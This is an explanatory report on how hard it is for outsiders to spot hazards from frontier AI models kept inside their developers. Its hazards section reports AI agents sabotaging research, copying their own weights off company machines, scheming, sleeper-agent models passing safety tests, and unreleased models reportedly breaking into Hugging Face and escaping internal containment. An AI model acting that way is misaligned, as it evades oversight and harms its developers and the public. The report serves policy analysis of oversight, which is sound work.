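# The limits of outside horizon scanning when frontier AI is deployed only internally

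## What are horizon scanning and internal deployment?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of emerging hazards or changes, so that institutions can prepare. Governments practise it in many fields, including food safety, health care and biosecurity. In artificial intelligence (AI), people who scan from outside the companies have relied mostly on released models, which anyone can test, misuse and report on. Internal deployment means that a company makes a working AI system available only within its own organisation, which leaves outsiders with no released model to examine. This problem is greatest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because those systems exist inside a company before they exist anywhere else.

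### From a sign to a warning

The European Commission defines horizon scanning as a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments", according to a study for the Commission cited in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019). Those developments can be risks, trends, persistent problems or matters at the margins of current thinking. The UK Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) uses a definition from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, in which the purpose of scanning is preparedness and the timeframe extends beyond the current parliamentary term. Scanning for AI hazards has the same purpose but often has to work on a timescale of months.

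GO-Science's handbook for officials, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), describes a fairly simple procedure for collecting signs. A small group of people from different backgrounds agrees on its sources. Each member then writes about one page a week on something new: what it is, how it relates to the policy in question, and why it might matter. Ten people produce sixty pages in six weeks. They read newspapers, professional journals, academic papers, blogs, social media and other bodies' scans, and they interview experts. Nearly all of this information is either public or comes from people willing to share it.

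Suppose one page is about posts from several security researchers saying that a new AI model finds flaws in old software unusually fast. To filter the items, GO-Science suggests that the group place each one on a grid, scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and pick perhaps four to eight for its report. Items that score high on both come first, but the group should also include unlikely items with a very large impact. The group would probably pick the item about software flaws.

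Someone then has to interpret the findings, working out whether the model is really better or the researchers are unusually skilled, and whose software is exposed. Cuhls calls this stage sense-making and separates it from scanning itself, which she says involves "no debate and no strategy building". Scanning alone produces vague findings, and a client can do little with them until someone turns them into advice. In the example, that means passing the warning to a national cybersecurity agency, which can tell hospitals what to patch.

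Much of the vocabulary comes from business strategy. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, noted that most of the firms caught unprepared by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had modern forecasting and planning systems. He wanted managers to respond to weak signals, which are early, ambiguous and incomplete signs that something important may be changing. Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, set out Ansoff's five levels of knowledge. At the first level, a manager only senses a threat or an opportunity. At the second, she knows where it comes from. At the third, she also knows, at least roughly, the nature, size and timing of its impact. At the fourth, she has some idea of the possible responses, and at the fifth, she can foresee the outcome. A weak signal belongs to the first or second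 level.

On their reading, Ansoff worried less that managers miss weak signals than that they search too little, too late, once they have one. So the right response to a weak signal is to look for more information, which requires somewhere to look. A sceptical outsider can run a released model that afternoon, but has to ask the company about an internal one.

Scholars have never fully agreed on what counts as a weak signal. In *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) follow the French futurist Michel Godet in defining it as a factor of change that is hardly perceptible now but will become a strong trend. Taken literally, this means that nobody can identify a weak signal until it is no longer weak. People who do horizon scanning therefore need a looser definition, in which the factor only may become a strong trend, and they have to accept false alarms.

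Ilmola and Kuusi describe three filters that, according to Ansoff, a sign must pass through before anyone acts on it. The surveillance filter is the set of methods an organisation uses to collect information. The mentality filter is the organisation's existing picture of the world, which tends to shut out whatever does not fit. The power filter is the habit managers have of neglecting or delaying news that would make them less important if it were true. Internal deployment affects the surveillance filter. Even a ministry with open-minded analysts and a minister eager to act will learn nothing from a sign that its methods cannot pick up.

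Scanning also differs from forecasting. GO-Science describes a forecasting model as projecting past trends forward using a fixed view of how the system works. A forecaster might take several years of AI test scores and extend the trend, while a scanner looks for developments the trend doesn't capture, such as a use of an AI model that no test covers. The British civil service's Government Analysis Function states in *Horizon scanning and futures thinking* that scanning does not aim to predict the future.

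Monitoring a known risk is narrower than horizon scanning. A laboratory that tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons knows what it is looking for and has decided in advance which results would be concerning. The two activities overlap, since the Commission's definition also covers persistent risks. But the difference matters in practice, because a regulator's reporting form can list only risks that someone has already thought of.

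### Who scans from outside

An outside scanner is anyone who looks for emerging AI hazards without working for the developer. Outside scanners differ considerably in what they can do with a warning.

Officials can brief ministers, prepare emergency services, change guidance or propose rules, and in some places they can demand answers from a company. Some governments also test models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models for national security risks before deployment, though *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes these evaluations as voluntary. Independent evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, can design tests to measure what was only a vague concern. Academics can check whether a finding holds up and explain why it occurs, though usually more slowly. Journalists can publish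 what they learn and protect sources who would never write to a regulator. Civil society groups can alert the people a hazard would affect, lobby for a response or go to court.

These people have unequal powers, but they have drawn on much the same evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that a release makes available: the product's arrival on the market, user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper write that internal deployment generates no such signals. This is a fair description of the ordinary case, though an internal model that interacts with computers outside the company can leave traces there.

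### The stages of a model's life

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper add that the system must already be doing work the company values, which distinguishes internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building the tool.

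Safety testing is harder to separate from internal deployment. In principle, testers use a model to learn about it, while other employees use it to get their work done. In practice, Stix and colleagues expect the two to overlap, because companies may discover what their systems can do, including harmful abilities, through everyday use by their own employees, which the industry calls "dogfooding". A restricted release gives access to customers or partners chosen by the company, and a public release gives it to anyone who accepts the terms of use. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, likewise divides deployment into internal, private and public forms, and acknowledges that very little is publicly known about internal deployment.

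After OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the model was available inside the company for six months before its public release in March 2023, according to Stix and colleagues. Models behind the major AI products typically spend months in safety testing, capability evaluation and refinement before release, according to AI Frontiers. During this period the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage restrictions, while employees may already be working with it. On release day customers receive the version with these safeguards, through an interface that meters and logs their use, and outsiders can begin to examine it closely.

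Those six months are GPT-4's release lag, the time between the start of a model's internal use and its public availability. Outsiders can date a release exactly, but they depend on what the company chooses to disclose about when internal use began. The measure also assumes that one stable model passes through every stage, and Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt this. With no customers to demand a stable version, a company can keep fine-tuning an internal system (training it further on new data), connecting it to other systems and splitting off variants. The model it eventually sells may be a variant of the one its staff used in the first month.

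GPT-4 is an example of a temporary lag, and such lags vary considerably in length. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a system for generating speech, in late 2022, and Stix and colleagues date its public availability to early 2024. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that another OpenAI model, which had reached gold-medal level at the most prestigious mathematics competition, would remain internal for several more months. A long lag does not necessarily mean that internal models are much more capable than public ones.

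When a company releases a model to selected partners, some outsiders see it before the public does. The commentary in AI Frontiers proposes giving cybersecurity firms this early access so that they can find and patch weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Such a release helps horizon scanning only partly, because the company chooses who sees the model, and those partners may have signed agreements that limit what they can tell anyone else.

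Other models are never released. Meta used a system named TestGen-LLM only internally, for Instagram and Facebook, and Google gives its engineers "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on its own proprietary data. Both are tools for one company's code, so there is nothing sinister about keeping them internal. A more serious example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says it will build a single product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that every system it builds before then will probably stay internal. They expect other companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems permanently internal too, though they admit that their evidence on current practice is limited. Outsiders cannot tell a delayed model from a permanently internal one until the delayed model is released.

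### How internal versions differ

Even when a company releases a model, the public version may differ from the one its employees use. Kwon and Casper describe it as common practice for companies to run "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. According to Stix and colleagues, safeguards often reduce capability, which gives people who want the most from a model a reason to loosen them.

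Internal and public AI systems can differ more in what they are permitted to do than in how they behave. A customer's chatbot cannot execute code on the developer's servers. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal research system might read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff with the right access can also rewrite its standing instructions. Internal systems may also get more computing power. Frontier companies run very large clusters of chips for training and serving models, and Stix and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an AI system helping to train its successor would get a large share of them. More computing power lets a system run more experiments and work on more problems at once, so the same model could achieve more inside the company than outside it.

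In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their comparison speculative and found no public evidence of what internal systems had permission to access. By January 2026, Kwon and Casper could cite more evidence, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. That figure shows heavy internal use, but not which systems held which permissions or who checked their work. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the difference between internal and public systems much better than its size. A scanner who tests only the public version should treat the result as a poor guide to what the internal one can do.

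### Why companies keep models inside

Testing is the least controversial reason for keeping a model internal. Even AI Frontiers, whose commentary presents hidden models as a national vulnerability, approves of companies spending months on it. Companies can take longer when a model is dangerous. OpenAI used its early Voice Engine prototype for safety research and to design safeguards, and Stix and colleagues commend this caution. Holding back a model that is good at cyberattacks keeps it from ordinary criminals but makes the company a more attractive target for thieves.

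Competitive advantage, by contrast, gives a company no natural release date. An AI company's scarcest labour is its researchers' work. If a model can do part of that work (AI research automation), the company gains by using it and may lose by selling it to rivals who would use it in the same way. Stix and colleagues argue that this incentive could outweigh the revenue from customers, especially if getting ahead makes it easier to stay ahead.

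The argument depends on a forecast of how large the internal speed-up will be compared with the sales forgone. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, companies were competing by releasing models more and more often, but they thought this pattern might quickly reverse. There is some precedent for a company holding back a strong model. They cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the statement does not establish that Anthropic held the model back because of rivalry.

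Cost may be another reason to keep a model internal, though the evidence for this is weak. Chips that serve the public are not available for research, so a company short of chips might reserve its largest model for its own staff. But Stix and colleagues cite an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and that a single query costs a few cents. At those prices, a developer has a strong incentive to spread the training cost over as many customers as possible. Cost would justify keeping a model internal only if each answer required far more computing power than customers were willing to pay for.

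## Which warning signs disappear when a model is not released, and which remain?

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a company can put the public at risk merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house, and that a test just before release comes too late to prevent this. It contrasted AI models with cars, which can sensibly be crash-tested before sale because they mainly endanger the customer. METR still wanted pre-release tests of AI models, because they can stop harms that outside users would cause.

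### Hazards that arise before release

A thief can steal a model as soon as its developer has trained it, by copying its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The risk lasts for as long as the company keeps the weights, even if it switches the model off. According to AI Frontiers, a foreign government that wants the newest technology has to steal an internal model, because a public one is already months old. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. A saboteur needs the same access as a thief, and could plant behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Researchers showed in 2024 that such "sleeper agent" models can pass safety tests.

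Employees can also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Kwon and Casper note that someone with the right permissions could accidentally turn an internal system towards a harmful goal with a badly designed prompt.

The model itself may take actions that nobody authorised. METR worried about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that sabotage research, copy their own weights off the company's machines or recruit human supporters. This could happen during training, before anyone uses the model. Stix and colleagues focus on "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that a system's developers did not intend. A company that unknowingly gave research work to a scheming system would also be giving it resources, and perhaps the job of checking other systems for the same fault. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios,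 attributes one such action, the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

Rapid acceleration of AI research is harder to recognise because no single event marks it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind their successors, which then make further improvements. This could be harmful if the ability to attack arrives before the ability to defend. Safety research may also fall behind because its results are harder to measure, and institutions already take years to respond to a new technology. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for the loop is limited, that a shortage of computing power could slow it, and that faster progress would also bring AI's benefits sooner.

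Acceleration could concentrate power. If a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide which dangerous abilities to develop. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could even accumulate enough power, undetected, to disrupt democratic institutions. This is the most speculative of the five hazards, since it requires both a very large acceleration and everyone else failing to react.

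A public release gives outsiders several chances to notice each hazard, or at least to judge how serious it would be. Without a release, they have much less evidence.

| Hazard | Signs that a public release would produce | What is left without a release |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or sabotage of the model | Independent tests of what a stolen copy could do; researchers' searches for planted behaviour; press interest in the company's security | The company's admission of a breach; stolen material that surfaces elsewhere; a sudden improvement in a rival's models |
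| Misuse by staff | Cases of similar misuse by customers, which show what the model makes possible | Complaints from victims; colleagues who report it |
| Unauthorised actions by the model | User reports of strange behaviour; independent tests for deception; press coverage of failures | Traces on other organisations' computers; the company's own incident reports |
| Rapid acceleration of AI research | Independent tests of research ability; customers' experience of using the model for research; competitors' measurements | Published research results; company figures on automation; estimates of computing power and staff numbers |
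| Concentration of power | Comparison by competitors and the press of what the company can do with what everyone else can do | Unusual commercial success or political influence; accounts from insiders |

Keeping a model internal removes more warning signs for some hazards than for others. A public release does little to reveal a theft, and an employee could misuse an unrestricted internal version just as privately after the release as before it. For those two hazards, what outsiders mainly lose without a release is their sense of what is at stake. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such systems exist are harder to fool because they can distrust suspicious images. Outsiders lose more in the case of unauthorised actions by the model, because many users would otherwise encounter its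 odd behaviour every day.

METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives it some protection from theft, because thieves may not know it is worth stealing.

### The circular information problem

Kwon and Casper explain why regulators would find it difficult to make up for the lost signs by demanding information. Ordinarily, a regulator establishes that an activity falls under its authority, demands information about it, checks whether the company complies with the rules and then enforces them. With an internal model, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how staff use it, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

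Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But the department can ask only the companies it knows about, and the bill's ban on deployment by noncompliant companies takes effect only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore breach the bill for years by running a highly capable system internally, and nobody would find out unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

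New York's RAISE Act partly solves this problem by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state and renew every two years. This gives the state a list of companies, but not of the models they run internally.

In one respect, the problem is less severe than it looks, because few companies can train frontier models and officials could name most of them without a register. But officials lack a reason to ask about a particular model and a particular ability. Even a weak outside sign is useful if it tells them what to ask for. A company can answer a vague request for safety information with hundreds of pages about something else, but an official who has heard that a certain internal model is unusually good at breaking into networks can ask for that model's cybersecurity test results.

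### Research results from unreleased models

Companies sometimes publish an unreleased model's results, and the most striking examples in 2026 came from mathematics. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an internal version of Astra, about a month before the company began releasing the model.

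Also in August, Anthropic announced that a Claude model it had not yet released had made progress on the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but had not proved it. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi* that the model worked on its own for about a day and a half, divided the task among 60 subagents and tried 650 ideas. Anthropic's mathematicians checked the result, then confirmed it with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

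Claims followed about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof came from an internal model that the company described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two did not match, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code still contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In late November, AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* described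 the Navier–Stokes proof as apparently correct but not yet fully vetted.

OpenAI released less about its next Millennium Prize claim. On 26 October, it announced that a model had solved the first of the problem's two parts by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical basis. The company convened a committee of five outside physicists, who accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. They published the code, about a million lines long. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that nobody had yet shared the 1,147-page written proof or explained why it was being withheld. The physicists "do not claim to fully understand" it.

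The best-verified result is the most recent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the standard statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, in case the original contained malicious code.

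The argument is too long for a human to read, so a computer check is the closest anyone can come to confirming it for now, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

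These checks establish that a theorem is true, but not which model helped to prove it or how much it helped. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge and do not discuss Claude's contribution. Alpöge himself wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His announcement did not state which version of Claude he had used, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mills reports that it was an unreleased "research" version. The theorem is about as certain as a theorem of that length can be, but the only evidence that it shows an unreleased model's ability is one employee's note and one news report.

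The Navier–Stokes result raises a similar doubt. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on their drafts. The company denies that the model drew on his unpublished work. If the model did, outsiders would overrate what it can do unaided.

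These results give outsiders reasonable advance warning. Outsiders heard about Astra's mathematical ability roughly a month before its release. They have known about the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof since 8 September, and Mills still described it as unreleased eleven weeks later. But such warnings depend on a company deciding to try its model on a famous problem. OpenAI did so only after it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and its agents then needed about 88 hours. Without those rumours, outsiders might have heard nothing about the model, even though it would have been just as capable.

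Companies can also choose which results to show. When OpenAI published its ten advances and their modest cost, Willison (2026) pointed out in the blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* calls such announcements "an unusual form of marketing". The Riemann proof appeared the day after Anthropic's record stock market debut, though this may have been a coincidence. According to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and wrote that he could not bear to wait longer.

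The greater limitation is that a proof shows what a model can do, not how dangerous it is. An analyst can infer from the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI's agents can work on a very hard problem for days, but not whether they could break into a power company's network, whether they stay within their instructions, or how well OpenAI guards the weights. Mathematics suits companies partly because they can publish a proof without giving anyone a weapon. Some research results are closer to a hazard. A few days before the ten advances, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found cryptographic weaknesses. But a regulator can reasonably treat a theorem as, at most, a reason to ask for the same model's safety tests.

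### Company statements and self-measured indices

Most company statements give outsiders much less to check than a Lean proof does. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Weil's colleagues repeated the claim, and that the researchers then admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Bloom could correct them immediately because both the list and the papers were public, but nobody outside a company can check its claims about internal research in this way.

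A regularly published figure is more useful than a one-off claim because outsiders can at least follow its direction. Google, for example, reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by 2026 the figure had reached 50%, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can publish such figures while their newest models are still internal, so the figures could give outsiders early warning. Their meaning is less clear, because the company decides what counts as AI-generated code and the figure does not separate the work of internal models from that of public ones. A doubling in the share of code also does not mean that research is going twice as fast, since people still have to choose the experiments and check the results.

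Chan and colleagues propose better measures of AI research automation, such as how researchers divide their time, how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems try to subvert oversight. Data on subversion attempts would reveal a hazard directly. But companies hold almost all of the data for these measures, and Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity may justify showing some of it only to auditors or government officials. A company that publishes the measures voluntarily can also stop when the results become embarrassing.

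### Computing power and electricity

A large data centre is much harder to hide. It needs land, a grid connection and many chips, and analysts can often find evidence of all three before the site opens. Estimates of computing power and electricity therefore have the longest lead time of any remaining sign, sometimes more than a year. Companies can keep contracts confidential or announce sites they never build, but they have few ways to mislead anyone about a building that already exists.

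These estimates are also the least specific. An analyst who knows how much electricity a site consumes still doesn't know whether its chips are serving customers, training a new model or running an internal one. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties start by estimating, from public sources, how a company divides its computing power among different uses and how many researchers it employs. If research computing grew quickly while the number of researchers stayed flat, AI could be doing more of the research, or the company could be running larger experiments.

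Some important activity is too small to appear in such estimates. Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann Hypothesis took 31 million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a trivial amount for a company that serves the public. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its attempt at the Millennium Prize Problems, but even that would be hard to detect in the electricity use of a large data centre. Such estimates can provide warning that a company is able to train a much larger model, but they are nearly useless for finding out what a model did recently.

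### Leaks and rumours

Leaks reveal inside information without a company's approval, so the company has less control over them. In July 2025, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. This was good evidence that the models existed, but a count of models does not show what any of them can do. Leaks are also too erratic to plan around, since the next one might come a year before a release or never.

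Rumours travel faster than outsiders tend to assume. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their breakthrough on 15 August, and by 1 September OpenAI had heard some version of the news. Competitors therefore still scrutinise each other to some extent even when neither has released anything. But the news was distorted by then. OpenAI heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, whereas Willison describes a breakthrough on one group of related problems. The news also circulated among mathematicians and AI researchers, and a health ministry has few contacts in either group.

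Insiders can describe hazards that cannot be seen from a proof. More than two dozen sources told Mills that advances in mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research had made unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic difficult to contain in internal tests. The number of sources makes the general picture more credible, but readers still cannot see the tests or judge how severe the failures were, and the sources may have been taking sides in the internal debates they described. A company cannot easily plant or prevent a story like this, although it can discourage employees from talking.

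### Extrapolation from public models

Outsiders can also estimate the capabilities of internal models from those of public models. An analyst fits a trend to the scores of successive public models and extends it by the number of months she thinks the internal model is ahead. The method is inexpensive, requires no cooperation from the developer and can provide a warning months before a release. However, it assumes that the trend will hold and that her guess about the internal model's lead is right.

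Both insiders and outsiders can guess wrong about what the best models can do. An OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes wrote that people at a frontier company usually know this "months before anyone else". But the result he was discussing, a gold-medal performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad, relied on recently developed techniques and surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers. An outsider extrapolating from earlier models would probably not have predicted it any better.

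Extrapolation also works better for test scores than for hazards. Stix and colleagues think it is impossible to extrapolate confidently from public evidence to the uses and risks of internal systems, which may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than anything outsiders have tested. Companies also decide which models independent testers get, though they cannot alter the scores those testers publish. According to Mills's sources, people at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models. If the companies did stop, analysts would have to extrapolate from increasingly old models, and their estimates would become less reliable as the need for them grew.

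### What silence is worth

The remaining signs will probably reveal fewer hazards than a public release would, so an official should treat the absence of an alarm as weaker evidence that the model is safe.

This example and its numbers are invented. A ministry wants to know whether a new model can attack hospital software well enough to be dangerous. Before hearing from anyone outside, its analysts put the chance at 5%, so they would expect 50 of 1,000 such models to be dangerous. They assume that outside scanners flag 10% of harmless models, 60% of dangerous public models and 20% of dangerous internal models.

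| | Public models (scanners catch 60%) | Internal models (scanners catch 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarm raised | 30 | 10 |
| Dangerous, no alarm | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless, alarm raised | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless, no alarm | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of danger after silence | 20 of 875, or 2.3% | 40 of 895, or 4.5% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 30 of 125, or 24% | 10 of 105, or 9.5% |

If scanners raise no alarm about a public model, the ministry's estimate of the chance of danger falls by more than half. For an internal model, it falls only from 5% to 4.5%, so the ministry should be almost as worried as before. An alarm raises the estimate almost fivefold for a public model but does not quite double it for an internal one. If scanners caught only 10% of the hazards in internal models, the same as their false-alarm rate, neither an alarm nor its absence would change the estimate.

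The most questionable assumption is that false alarms stay equally common. Fewer people can comment on an internal model, so there may be fewer mistaken reports about it. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2% while scanners still caught 20% of hazards, an alarm would raise the chance of danger to about 34%, higher than for the public model, but silence would still leave it at about 4.1%. The ministry would therefore have good reason to act on one of these rare alarms, but could take almost no reassurance from silence.

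## How far ahead of public models are internal ones?

The further ahead internal models are, the more outsiders lose by this silence. If a company's internal model is only slightly better than its public one, tests of the public model are still a fair guide to the internal one. The most detailed measurements of this gap come from Anthropic, which gave METR data on its unreleased models in 2026.

### Release lags

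Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced the model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's test scores, gives the announcement date as 7 April 2026. The date for employee access, late February, comes from a METR chart that dates each internal model by when most employees could use it. Brinton uses the chart in *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

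The release lag is probably at least six weeks. Some researchers may have had the model before most of their colleagues did, and a company can announce a model without making it available to everyone. However, the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

OpenAI has had longer lags. One model that made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics was still unreleased in late July, after the company had pulled it back over safety concerns, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was still unreleased eleven weeks after the company published the proof in September.

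Both OpenAI figures are also minimums, because the models were still internal when journalists wrote about them. More generally, an average of completed lags will tend to be too short, because it includes models released quickly but leaves out those still internal, some of which may never be released.

### METR's study of Anthropic

To find out how much better an internal model is, someone has to give it and the public models the same tests, because a lag doesn't show this. Anthropic had done so, and METR's staff examined the results at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

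The main measure in the public version is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the original index combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. Anthropic also uses internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A higher AECI score means a model does better on the tests overall. A single point has no everyday meaning, but analysts can track how many points Anthropic's models gain each year and compare a new model with that trend.

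METR's chart includes public and internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent internal ones appear under codenames, and that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the study, Rodriguez describes three of the internal models as better than any the public has seen.

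METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that the company made roughly two years of historical progress in one. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is sensible because the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index used to score the models measures the wrong things.

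The result also depends on how METR analyses the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the speed-up is less certain than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies.

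METR says its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration could be too high or too low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration if Anthropic is speeding up further by automating more research tasks.

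METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but says this share is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

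In informal polls, staff with the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

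Even so, a factor of 12 is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the study, calculates what a doubling would require. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If each had previously contributed half, and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra computing power takes nine times (three squared) as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her assumptions are loose, so the match with the polls is only mildly reassuring.

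### One jump or a steeper line?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledges that outsiders find it difficult to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public Claude models illustrate this difficulty, since they can be interpreted in a much less worrying way than METR interprets them.

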